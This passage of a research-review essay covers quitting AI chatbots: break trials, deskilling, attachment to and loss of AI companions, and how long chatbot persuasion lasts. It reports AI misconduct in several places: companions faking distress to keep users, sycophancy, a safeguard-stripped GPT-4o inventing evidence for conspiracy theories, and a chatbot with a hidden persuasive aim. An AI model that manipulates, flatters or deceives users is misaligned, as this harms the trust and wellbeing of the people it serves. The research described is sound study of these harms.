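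People who had just been paid to avoid AI may have wanted to believe, or to tell the researchers, that they had changed. Or they may have cut down on services other than ChatGPT, which the logs don't cover. The follow-up group was self-selected, and the logged data were noisy enough to hide a modest reduction. Still, a 14-day break clearly did not lead most of these people to abandon ChatGPT.

The ChatGPT users had little reason to cut down afterwards, since nobody had told them that it was manipulating them and most had been using it to get things done. Facebook users who stopped for four weeks in 2018 used it less afterwards, whereas those who stopped for a week in 2020 went back to opening the app as often as before. Longer breaks may work better, as one would expect if habits weaken over several weeks, but these trials differ in too many other ways to be sure.

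Payment also replaces the first two steps in the chain, noticing and deciding. Someone who leaves after discovering that a chatbot lied to them loses no bonus by going back, but their reason for leaving doesn't end after 14 days, as the payment does. No trial has yet paid people to leave a system that was manipulating them, or tested whether people stay away longer out of anger than they do for $80.

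### What stopping costs at work

In Zhao and colleagues' trial, the long break did not significantly change how many hours people worked. This is only weak evidence that stopping has no downside, because many people work fixed hours whatever tools they have. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Taking a two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness in users, study shows*, the study did not establish whether the quality or quantity of their work changed.

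*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 11 people in South Korea who relied heavily on language models, including students, a software developer and an English teacher. The researchers asked them to go without the models for four working days. One did not follow the rules, so the results cover ten. Participants wrote a diary entry whenever they felt the urge to use a model and gave an interview afterwards.

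Several participants coped by lowering their standards or putting work off. One graduate student who normally had ChatGPT correct her English e-mails to her professor decided they didn't have to be perfect during the study. She also postponed tasks until the four days were over. Others were surprised by how long tasks took. The English teacher rearranged her schedule or worked overtime because finding materials was slow.

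People who expect to start using AI again can postpone work until then, but people who quit for good eventually have to do it without AI, either more slowly or less well. Short trials may therefore understate how much people lose by quitting permanently. They may also overstate it, because people who quit for good have time to find other methods.

As in Zhao and colleagues' trial, the break pushed some people to ask others for help, and two of them found this more useful than asking a language model. But participants also worried about being a burden. One feared being seen as a "finger princess", Korean slang for somebody who asks others things she could easily look up. The more people rely on chatbots for small questions, the stranger it may seem to ask a colleague instead, which would make it harder to be the first to stop using chatbots.

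Participants felt a similar pressure to keep up. An electrical engineering student who had once thought that using language models was cheating now said, "you're the only one losing out if you don't." Another student's professor had told him to use one to get his paperwork over with. This resembles the TikTok trap, except that the pressure comes from competition at work instead of friendship. An employee may dislike how an assistant behaves but keep using it because being the only one without it would put them at a disadvantage. If the employer requires the assistant, an employee who wants to stop using it may have to leave the job.

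All ten participants said that using language models had held back their skills. The developer called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug", because he was used to copying code back and forth without fully understanding it. Another participant said she would not have joined the study if a coding assignment had been due that week, since she had never done one without ChatGPT. The study may therefore have missed some of the people who would have found it hardest to stop.

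Stopping also had benefits for several people, who understood their work better when they had to reason it through themselves and felt more strongly that it was their own. Oh and colleagues argue that the disruption shouldn't be treated as a loss of skill, because people had reorganised their work around a tool, as they do around a search engine, and would struggle for a while without it.

Four days of diaries can't show whether a person has lost a skill, is out of practice or never had it. Stronger evidence of loss comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun to use AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies.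 After the doctors had become used to it, that fell to 22.4% in colonoscopies they performed without it.

The study compared two periods without random assignment, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. If the AI caused the drop, the doctors would be worse off on the day they stopped than if they had never started. A general-purpose assistant could have the same effect on someone who has let it do their writing or coding for years. This effect would make *W* rise with use even if the assistant got no better.

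## Who becomes attached to an AI companion, and what does losing it cost?

Most people in Zhao and colleagues' trial used ChatGPT for practical tasks and felt no worse after two weeks without it. Leaving may hurt people who rely on a chatbot for company much more. Some have already experienced such a loss, because companies have repeatedly changed or shut down the companions they were attached to.

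### How many people are attached?

In a survey of 2,028 British adults, reported in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, 33% had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, while 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) cites a poll in which 27% of Americans used chatbots for personal matters such as relationship advice, romantic chats or social connection.

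These figures measure use, which is much more common than attachment or dependence. Someone who asks ChatGPT how to word an apology to a sister has used it for a personal matter but would hardly miss it. An attached user would be sad to lose it, and a dependent one would struggle without it.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this share came to about 1.2 million people. The estimate covers only what users revealed in their messages that week. Most people use ChatGPT for reasons other than companionship, so the share on a companion app is presumably much higher.

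Leaving is probably hard for more than 0.15% of chatbot users, since some dependent people show no sign of dependence in a given week. It is probably hard for fewer than 4% of adults, since many who seek comfort from AI every day could manage without it. A figure of about 1% of adults, or about half a million people in Britain, would fit both bounds. That figure is a guess, because the bounds are loose and describe different populations.

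### How attachment develops

People often become attached to an AI without meaning to. Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *My Boyfriend is AI*, analysed the 1,506 top-ranked posts on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum for people in relationships with chatbots. In 10.2% of the posts, the relationship had grown unintentionally out of practical use, while in 6.5% the user had sought out a companion. Lee, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT*, interviewed 13 people with AI companions. None had intended to start a romance; they had been applying for jobs, asking for advice about work or writing stories. Never starting is the surest protection against a manipulative companion, but it does little for people who become attached while using an AI for something else.

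Practical use and closeness also go together later on. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, reanalysed a survey of 467 British and American adults who used AI socially, three-quarters of whom named a general-purpose assistant as their companion. The researchers grouped them by five measures:

- how far usefulness motivated them
- how enriching they found the conversations
- how much in tune with the AI they felt
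- whether they thought it could have feelings
- how far they felt it overlapped with their own identity

Users fell into five groups, ranging from people who treated the AI as a useful object to people with an intimate bond. Those with an intimate bond still valued the AI's usefulness, so an attached user who leaves may lose both an assistant and a confidant. People could feel close to the AI without believing that it had a mind. A woman in Lee's study said she could love her companion knowing that "he's not human and he doesn't love me back".

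Many attached users describe difficult circumstances. About half of Lee's interviewees mentioned past trauma, and eight of the 13 said, without being asked, that they were autistic or had ADHD. Chen and Hiniker's second paper on the 16 young adults with clinging companions, *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), reports that participants turned to an AI when they were lonely, facing exams or at odds with their families. One had just learned that her father was cheating. But these studies recruited people who already had companions, so they can't show how many people in similar circumstances try a chatbot without becoming attached.

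### Who stays for a year?

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Of those 439, 108 (25%) had stopped using the app. The other 743 users did not complete the second survey, so the share of the original group that had stopped could be anywhere from 9%, if all 743 were still using the app, to 72%, if none were. It is probably above 25%, because people who have given up an app have less reason to answer questions about it.

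The people who had built the app most deeply into their daily lives were the most likely to stay (odds ratio 1.95). That ratio probably compares people one standard deviation apart, in which case about 14% of fairly heavy users quit, compared with about 39% of fairly light ones. Using the app mainly for companionship made no significant difference (odds ratio 1.03), and neither did confiding in it. This suggests that how often people use a chatbot predicts who will leave better than what they say they want from it.

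Zhang and colleagues asked the 331 continuing users to describe their relationship with chatbots in their own words, at the start and again a year later. The share who mentioned some form of companionship rose from 52% to 66%. Some of the people who came to Character.AI for entertainment were evidently finding company there too.

### Do companions make people lonely?

Whether leaving would help depends on whether companions make people lonely or lonely people seek out companions. Zhang and colleagues cite Folk and Dunn (2026) among the studies that associate companion use with loneliness, problematic reliance or less social contact offline. Their own results point the same way, but the link to well-being is very weak. People who engaged with chatbots one standard deviation more intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person, by 0.17 SD. Each standard deviation of time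 with others went with about 0.15 SD of well-being. Multiplying the two gives the effect that would run through lost human contact:

$$-0.17 \times 0.15 \approx -0.03 \text{ SD}$$

The paper reports −0.02 SD, and either figure is too small for a person to notice. Chatbot use may not be the cause. Zhang and colleagues controlled for people's earlier well-being and chatbot use, but they measured later chatbot use, time with others and well-being in the same survey. Someone who had moved to a new city that year might see fewer people, feel worse and talk to Character.AI more, all because of the move.

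Sahandi and Banks found that people with closer bonds felt much more strongly that the AI gave them care and belonging, but the closeness of the bond was only weakly related to how lonely they were in general. A companion may meet a need for connection during the conversation and leave the rest of the person's social life largely unchanged.

In experiments, researchers decide who uses an AI companion, which avoids the problem of lonely people choosing companions for themselves. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes research in which talking to an AI companion temporarily relieved loneliness, more than watching YouTube or writing a journal did and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another study, texting a companion every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly assigned human peer, though the human pairs had met briefly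 beforehand. In a month-long trial, Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit or harm to social or emotional health.

For most companion users, then, quitting should mean losing some short-lived comfort and perhaps gaining a little time with others. But those averages come mostly from people with weak bonds to their companions. The best evidence on strong bonds comes from cases where companies broke them.

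### When a companion disappears

When Character.AI had an outage on 10 June 2025, posts on the app's Reddit forum surged to more than 30 times the average, according to the UK AI Security Institute. The forum has about 2.5 million members and normally gets around 33 posts an hour. Many posts during outages described anxiety, depression and restlessness, which the institute calls self-described symptoms of withdrawal. Some people said they were losing sleep or neglecting their responsibilities.

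The surge came to about 1,000 posts an hour (30 times 33). Even if a different person had written each one, only one member in 2,500 would have posted in that hour. Many people also visit a forum during an outage just to ask whether the service is down for everyone. The surge shows that some users felt distressed within hours of losing access, but not what share of users did.

Users can also lose a companion while the app keeps working. In February 2023, the Italian data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors on Replika, and the company abruptly removed erotic role-play from the app. The change also affected paying adults outside Italy. Some felt romantically rejected when their companions suddenly refused them, and others called their companions "lobotomized".

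De Freitas and colleagues, who also ran the farewell experiments, compared Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after this update. They did the same for August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Boles reports the results, which cover 54,861 posts:

| | Negative posts before | Negative posts after | Posts about losing a bond that also mentioned mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, February 2023 | 13% | 38% | about 20% |
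| ChatGPT, August 2025 | 20% | 33% | about 15% |

The stronger reaction on the Replika forum fits the app's focus on intimate relationships. Replika users also had no warning, whereas OpenAI had announced its update. But fewer than four in ten posts were negative after the Replika change. The last column counts words such as "depressed" and "can't cope", so it does not measure diagnoses. De Freitas told Boles that he would expect forum users to react more strongly than the average person.

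Later in 2023 a companion app called Soulmate shut down altogether, and some of its users held digital funerals. Jaime Banks, who co-wrote the survey analysis above, studied their reactions. Lai (2026) summarises her findings in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*. Users spoke of the loss as a deletion, a departure or a death. Those who thought of the companion as a personality that could live anywhere tried to "reincarnate" it on another service, while those who thought it existed only on Soulmate mourned it.

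### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days of removing it in August 2025, but retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. The protest therefore lasted for months, and two studies tracked it through the hashtag #keep4o on X.

Lai analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. One user, whose companion was called Hugh, wrote, "I wish I got a chance to say goodbye." Another wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

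Few of these users talked about moving to another service. Lai explains this with Hirschman's distinction between exit (leaving) and voice (complaining). Someone who believes that their companion exists only in one company's model can't move it elsewhere, so they can only complain. This attachment leads users to complain loudly, which did get GPT-4o back for six months, but it also makes leaving very hard.

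On r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, by contrast, Lee and colleagues found that the update rarely ended relationships, and people shared instructions for rebuilding a companion on Claude or Grok. Neither the forum nor the protest hashtag shows how most attached users responded, because the hashtag attracts people who want the old model back and the forum attracts people who want to keep a companion going by any means. Some users were pleased with the change, including one person in Lee's survey who liked that their companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic" after the switch to GPT-5.

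The second study of the hashtag, Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), covers 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship, and 28% said nothing else could replace it. Only 2.3% of all the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about alternatives.

The number of posts makes the movement look larger than it was. The posts in Wu's study came from 6,270 accounts, which posted about ten times each, and those in Lai's came from 381. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users. Many attached users would never post under a hashtag, so the number of people who were upset could be higher than these counts.

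### China's companions close

The largest closures came in China on 15 July 2026, when rules against AI services that induce emotional dependence took effect. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen both dropped their companion features that day. Qwen closed its companions immediately, while Doubao's users had until 15 October to move their characters to a sister app, Maoxiang. They had created more than 8 million characters by May 2024, according to Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026), though many were probably experiments that nobody had talked to for months.

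One user, a 24-year-old postgraduate called Li, had talked to a character from a video game for about two years, at times for more than five hours a day. She credited him with pulling her out of a spiral of self-doubt. "The platform's decision effectively ended our relationship," she said. She accepted that the company had to follow the law but thought it had shown no regard for what users had invested.

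Another user, called Chen, had modelled her companion on an ex-boyfriend and uploaded recordings of his voice. They exchanged more than 35,000 messages in about eight months, or roughly 140 a day. Her use had become an addiction and made her cling to the past, but the closure does not seem to have relieved her. She joined a group campaigning for users' rights, moved her data to Maoxiang and paid another platform for a new version of her ex. The replacements did not feel the same, and seven weeks after the closure she was still willing to pay Doubao to restore the original companion.

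Her case shows how much a person can still want an AI companion after someone else ends their use of it. It is only one case, and it may not be typical, because reporters writing about grief look for people who are grieving.

### Endings that users choose

Forced losses may not reliably show what happens when people choose to leave. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, compared the two. They call any event that disrupts a bond with an AI companion a "discontinuation", whether the user, the company or an outside circumstance causes it.

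The researchers collected 307,717 posts from five Reddit forums and had an AI model search them for discontinuations. It flagged 86,551, or 28%. That figure greatly overstates the number of discontinuations, since only 10% of the posts in a random sample the researchers read were about discontinuation. They based their conclusions on a close reading of about 800 posts, which they chose in rounds until new posts stopped adding anything.

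Users reacted very differently to similar events, depending largely on whether they thought the change was reversible. Many believed their companion was still intact behind a new safety filter or model, and kept trying to rescue it by pasting in old conversations, rewriting instructions or looking for ways around the filter. One user described feeding archives and letters to a chatbot only for the companion to "glitch, and die again", and added, "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain." People who saw the loss as final were more likely to look back on the relationship and move on.

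Users who ended the relationship themselves showed more closure. They asked for less help, made fewer attempts to restore the companion and more often wrote about it in the past tense. Poonsiriwong and colleagues think this is because these users knew exactly what had changed and why. One user set strict rules, including "no 'one last message'" and no replacement character, and kept to them with support from other people. Another said a companion had helped them realise they were transgender, and left to live that life offline.

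Leaving could still hurt when the user chose to do it. One married father had used an app to play a prince protected by a female knight. He uninstalled it because the story was taking over his thoughts, and afterwards wrote, "Now I feel empty."

This comparison probably overstates the effect of choosing to leave. People who decide to leave are often ready to, perhaps because the bond has already weakened or because they have somebody else to talk to. People also naturally express closure in a farewell post, whereas those asking how to restore a companion have not given up. People who quit a companion app tend to stop reading its forum, so a user who posted a calm goodbye and reinstalled the app a month later may never have reported going back. Chosen endings were also less common in the posts.

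A forced loss probably hurts more than a chosen one, so the grief of Replika or Doubao users is probably worse than what most people would feel if they chose to leave. People who leave by choice can also easily return when they feel lonely. Users of a closed service don't have that option, so forced closures are almost no evidence of how many voluntary leavers would stay away.

Seven of the 16 young adults Chen and Hiniker interviewed had been through a breakup with their AI, and five of the seven went back. Some of these breakups may not have been choices, since participants also described losing access to a chat as a kind of breakup. One woman stopped talking to her companion because she doubted that the relationship was authentic, but she could not bear even a few days without anyone to tell about a good meal. She compared it to "taking drugs". A man returned after about a year because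 he was lonely.

Others left without a struggle because they no longer needed the companion. An 18-year-old had used his to cope with exam stress and lost interest once the exams were over. A woman who had started using Character.AI after a breakup with a human partner began spending more time with friends, and deleted the app about two months later. These cases are encouraging for people whose troubles are temporary, but they also mean that leaving is easiest when life is going well. Someone whose loneliness lasts for years may never stop needing a companion.

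### How long does the grief last?

None of these studies measured how losing a companion affected people over time. That would require questioning the same people before the loss and several times afterwards, but the studies of Replika, Soulmate and GPT-4o began with what people posted or said after the change.

The number of #keep4o posts fell gradually after GPT-4o's retirement in February 2026, perhaps because people were recovering or because they had given up on a campaign that could no longer succeed. But Wu's data end on 31 March, and De Freitas and colleagues stopped counting 30 days after each update.

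Lee and colleagues tracked the tone of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI for longer, into late 2025. The arrival of GPT-5 caused only a small immediate change, but the forum's mood, which had been slowly improving, then began to slowly worsen. This is not what one would expect from a single shock followed by recovery. But members had new reasons to complain during those months. In September, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of an emotional conversation, regardless of which one the user had picked. The people posting also changed over time, and those who had got over the loss may have stopped posting.

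Zhang's survey came closest to measuring how losing a companion affects well-being, because it recorded well-being twice, a year apart, in a group that included 108 people who had quit. However, its main analyses examined how heavy use relates to well-being, rather than how the people who quit fared. The Doubao closure was an unusual chance to do better, because people had three months' notice that their characters would be deleted, which was enough time to survey users in July and again after October.

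Without such a study, it is reasonable to expect that most people recover within weeks or months and a few take much longer, as happens after human breakups. That comparison is uncertain because an AI companion, unlike most former partners, remains available in slightly altered form to anyone who reinstalls the app.

### What leavers give up

Companions also benefit some people, who lose that benefit if they leave. Among the popular posts that Pataranutaporn and colleagues analysed, 25.4% described a clear net benefit and 3.0% a net harm. Reduced loneliness appeared in 12.2% and better mental health in 6.2%, while 9.5% acknowledged emotional dependence. These proportions are certainly too favourable, because the posts were the highest-ranked ones on a supportive forum. An AI model classified them, and its labels showed only moderate agreement with a second model's.

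Still, some individual accounts are hard to dismiss. One user with borderline personality disorder said they find talking to people exhausting because they tend to read a threat into every glance. They said they stopped doing this with their companion and had more energy left for human friends. "Solin isn't my life, and I could technically live without him," they wrote, but they said the companion improved their life every day.

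How much a person loses by leaving an AI companion depends partly on whether the benefits last after they leave. A woman in Chen and Hiniker's study said a summer of pep talks from her Replika companion had left her confident enough to make many good friends when she started college. Another woman, who has depression and anxiety, takes her medication more reliably because her companion on Claude reminds her to and she never has to pretend to it that she is well. She would probably lose that help if she left. A third participant stopped taking anxiety medication and gave up therapy while relying on his companion. He says he feels much better, but people who have done this have less to fall back on if the companion changes or shuts down.

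Support of this kind raises *W*, the payment a person would need to give up the companion, and it does so for good reasons as well as bad ones. A user who discovers that her companion fakes distress to keep her talking may sensibly stay if she has no one else to talk to at three in the morning.

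## Does leaving undo persuasion that has already worked?

Someone who quits a chatbot leaves with the beliefs it has already given them. Those beliefs may fade, last, or lead the person to do something they can't undo. Experiments on AI persuasion are a good test of this because most participants talk to a chatbot for a few minutes and don't use it again. When researchers question them weeks later, they are in effect measuring how much of the persuasion remains after a person leaves.

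### How far a short conversation moves people

The best-known experiment used persuasion for a good purpose. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered their particular reasons with evidence. A control group chatted about something unrelated. The three-round conversations took 8.4 minutes on average, according to Neuroscience News. Belief in the theory fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. A correction from September 2026 is accompanied by a summary that gives the number of believers in the main analyses as 2,044. That summary says only that the effect "remained", while the original article, quoted by Nieman Lab, said it had "persisted undiminished".

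AI can also move people on ordinary political questions. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told the models to argue for a particular position and compared people's opinions afterwards with a control group's. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, 41% more than a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

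Opinions about presidential candidates moved less. In late summer 2024, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had Americans talk to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that more than 2,300 people took part, for about six minutes each. A chatbot that supported a voter's own candidate had little effect. One that supported the opposing candidate moved voters towards that candidate by about 2 to 4 points on a 100-point scale, depending on which side they had started from. In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs, the shifts reached double digits, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*. Voters had presumably thought less about psychedelics than about Trump,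 which may explain the larger shifts.

Lin and colleagues estimate that about a third of the shift in candidate preference remained more than a month later, or a quarter if everyone who skipped the follow-up had returned to their old view. Both figures come from checking whether the people who moved furthest during the study were still furthest from their starting point. This method could also count people who changed their minds for reasons other than the chatbot's arguments. When the researchers directly compared the randomly assigned groups, about 26% of the effect remained, but this was too small to distinguish from chance.

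Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran the longest follow-up, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They had AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and human persuaders, including world champion debaters, try to change people's views on ten British policy issues. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, they questioned 2,782 of those people again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, leaving 14% of it. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

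### What someone still carries after one chat

For an experiment on immigration reported in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) recruited 5,198 Americans. Some talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower fees that state colleges charge local residents. Others watched a three-minute video in which a teacher argued for the same policy, or a video about something else. The researchers questioned 3,412 of the participants again five weeks later.

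Both the chatbot and the teacher raised support for the policy by about 13 percentage points at first and about 5 points five weeks later. The share that lasted is

$$\frac{5}{13} \approx 38\%$$

Out of 100 people who had this conversation and never went back, about 13 more supported the policy that day than would have otherwise. Five weeks later, the difference was about 5 people. Leaving and waiting had undone about three-fifths of the effect, without anybody arguing the other side.

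The share of the effect that lasted depends on how one measures opinion. These figures count only people who became supporters. Someone who goes from agreement back to indifference no longer counts, but may still be less opposed than before talking to the chatbot. On the study's main scale, which averages three five-point questions, the chatbot's effect fell from 0.363 to 0.206, so 57% of it lasted.

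| Study | Topic | Effect straight afterwards | Follow-up | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | Conspiracy theories | 20% less belief | 2 months | Effect remained |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | British politics | About 10 points | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues | US presidential candidates | 2–4 points | Over a month | About a third |
| Chen and colleagues | College fees for immigrants | About 13 points | 5 weeks | 38% |
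| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | British policies | 12.9 points | 5–10 months | 14% |

The fading seems to slow down. If 60% of the remaining effect vanished every month, only 1% would be left after five months and 0.01% after ten. The 2026 study found 14%. The 60% and 14% figures come from different experiments with different models, and the uncertainty around the 1.9 points means the true share could be from 3% to 26%. Still, a small part of the change appears to last much longer than the rest.

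There is little sign that persuasion by AI fades more slowly than other kinds. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) suggests that it might, since shifts in moral judgement lasted 14 days. But two weeks is a short test, and in Chen's experiment the effects of the chatbot and the teacher's video faded at almost exactly the same rate. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) tested, in an experiment with 400 people, whether a reflective conversation with an AI could make them more willing to accept that they might be wrong, and found that the effect did not fade over two weeks. A change in how people approach their beliefs may last longer than a change in one opinion, but two weeks is too short to tell.

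A single chat is also the mildest case. Suppose someone had a conversation like Chen's every five weeks, each one added 13 points, and 38% of the accumulated shift remained by the next. The shift would level off at about 21 points just after each conversation, and about 8 would remain five weeks after the last one. Real conversations would probably add less each time as the arguments grew familiar. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as an open question. It matters here because people who want to leave a chatbot have usually talked to it many times.

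### Do people listen in the first place?

All these researchers paid people to take part. Outside a study, somebody who sees a chatbot starting an argument about immigration can ignore it, and most people probably would. Chen and colleagues build this into a case against alarm. They borrow a distinction from the political scientist John Zaller, who argued that people have to *receive* a political message before they can *accept* it. Experiments usually measure only acceptance, because they guarantee that the message gets through. The effect on the public is the product of the two:

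$$\text{average shift} = P(\text{receive}) \times \text{shift among those who receive}$$

Chen and colleagues estimated the first factor by running advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. If 5 points of the effect lasted, as in the experiment, showing the advertisement to 10,000 people would produce about 88 conversations and 4 lasting supporters. Showing it to half of all American adults would produce about 57,000 lasting supporters.

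The researchers estimate that winning one vote this way costs $48 to $74, compared with $100 for conventional video advertisements. This comparison favors chatbots because it assumes that a chatbot works as well in real life as in a paid study, while a video keeps only 1% of its effect, the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they consulted. With the median expert's estimate of 14%, winning a vote by video would cost about $7.

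Some evidence suggests that people need little encouragement to keep reading once they have started. Participants in the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, yet they continued for an average of seven. But they had chosen to take part in a study, and Chen and colleagues found that paid participants engaged more willingly with the chatbot than people recruited on Meta.

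The argument is strong when the persuader is an outsider, such as a campaign or a foreign government, that has to lure strangers into talking to a bot. It is much weaker when the persuader is an assistant that people already consult every day. The UK AI Security Institute reports that people increasingly use AI to research political issues. Somebody who asks their usual assistant whether to support a policy doesn't have to be lured into a conversation. If 10,000 such people had a conversation as persuasive as Chen's, about 500 would become lasting supporters instead of 4. If everyday conversations were only a tenth as persuasive, about 50 would. Chen and colleagues expect the risk to rise as more people use chatbots, and think chatbots will probably become more persuasive as users come to trust them.

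This assumes that the assistant takes a side, which most don't do openly, and that users ask it about politics, which many never do. On a companion app, the relevant messages are mostly about the user's own life, and users read them without any advertising.

Daily use might also make people harder to persuade, but the evidence conflicts. In the experiments on promoting conspiracy theories discussed below, frequent AI users were persuaded less than others, while people who trusted AI were persuaded more. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that neither familiarity with chatbots nor trust in them affected how much people were persuaded.

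Another objection to the experiments is that participants in Lin's study knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the results would carry over to real politics (Nature Asia, 2025). However, this knowledge seems to matter little. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a follow-up to the work on conspiracy beliefs, the researchers told some participants outright that the AI would try to change their minds. Their belief still fell by 9.1 points, with no detectable difference from participants who were not warned.

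Limited exposure protects people who rarely use chatbots, and a daily user who leaves gets the same protection from then on. Leaving does nothing to undo the effect of messages they have already accepted.

### Persuasion that nobody needs to undo

Much of this persuasion is welcome. A person who reads good evidence and stops believing that the moon landing was fake has no reason to want the old belief back. Whether lasting effects benefit or harm people depends on whether the AI was right or misled them.

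Users have trouble telling whether accurate or inaccurate claims persuaded them. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In the 2026 study, the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how much people changed their views, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Listeners whose partner made more inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel that the partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one).

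In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested deception directly. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. With a version of GPT-4o that had its safeguards removed, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The ordinary version changed belief nearly as much in both directions. Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 also raised belief, while GPT-5.2 mostly refused and argued against the theories instead.

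Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut the rise to 4.6 points. Some of the rise remained because a chatbot can mislead people with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context, and checking each statement would not expose this.

The people whom the AI misled with arguments for the theory rated its arguments as stronger and its manner as more collaborative than people who heard it argue against the theory. Their trust in AI also rose more. Successful deception can therefore weaken a user's wish to leave, and its effects can persist after they have left.

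We know less about how long such false beliefs last. Costello and colleagues corrected them straight after the experiment, as research ethics requires, so they could not measure how long the beliefs would otherwise have lasted. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which studied 1,035 people talking to a chatbot with a hidden aim, measured beliefs only immediately afterwards. The figures of a third or two-fifths after a month come from models that argued openly for a position, often with a mixture of true and false claims. Belief in a pure falsehood might fade faster if the person keeps meeting evidence against it, or more slowly if the belief makes them distrust that evidence.

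### Can a correction reverse a false belief?

The corrections in the conspiracy experiments worked well. The researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second AI conversation then rebutted the false claims one by one. In the experiment with the unguarded model, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first AI conversation. One participant began 49% confident that the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behaviour. That confidence rose to 99% after GPT-4o invented evidence for the claim, and fell to 10% after the correction.

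This is encouraging for anyone who leaves a chatbot and then consults a second source, as Allan Brooks did when Gemini discredited his supposed mathematical discovery. But the conditions were close to ideal. The correction came within minutes, from a system that had exact information about which false claims the person had heard. The participants had started out undecided and had not spent months defending the theory to their families. Some may also have rated their belief extra low because they had just learned they had been fooled.

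Someone who quits a manipulative chatbot gets no such debriefing. They would have to suspect a particular belief, remember what the chatbot told them and find a source they trust more. Old conversations would help, since a friend or another AI could check them. Deleting the account may destroy the best record of which claims need checking.

A general warning would probably do less than a specific rebuttal. In *Just the Facts*, the AI reduced conspiracy beliefs far less when it had to persuade people without evidence or reasoned counterarguments. Halving the length of its replies weakened the effect much less. An effective correction can apparently be short, but it has to address the facts.

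Corrections can also wear off. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which an AI corrected people's misconceptions. By the two-month follow-up, belief in the misconception had risen again by about 6 points among people who had been corrected. Over the same period, it fell by nearly 10 points among people whose AI had not tried to correct them. The correction's advantage therefore shrank more because uncorrected people gave up the misconception than because corrected people returned to it. People who dropped out of the uncorrected group may have been more attached to the misconception than those who stayed, in which case the decline was smaller than it looks. If the decline is real, some false beliefs weaken with time even when nobody argues against them.

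Correction helps less when a chatbot has changed someone's values. Rebutting a false claim about aircraft trails is straightforward, but a person who has come to judge some act more leniently may not have accepted any false claim. Correction also helps less when a companion chatbot has convinced someone that their friends don't really understand them. No fact sheet addresses that belief, though a friend might change it by being understanding.

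### Acts that leaving cannot take back

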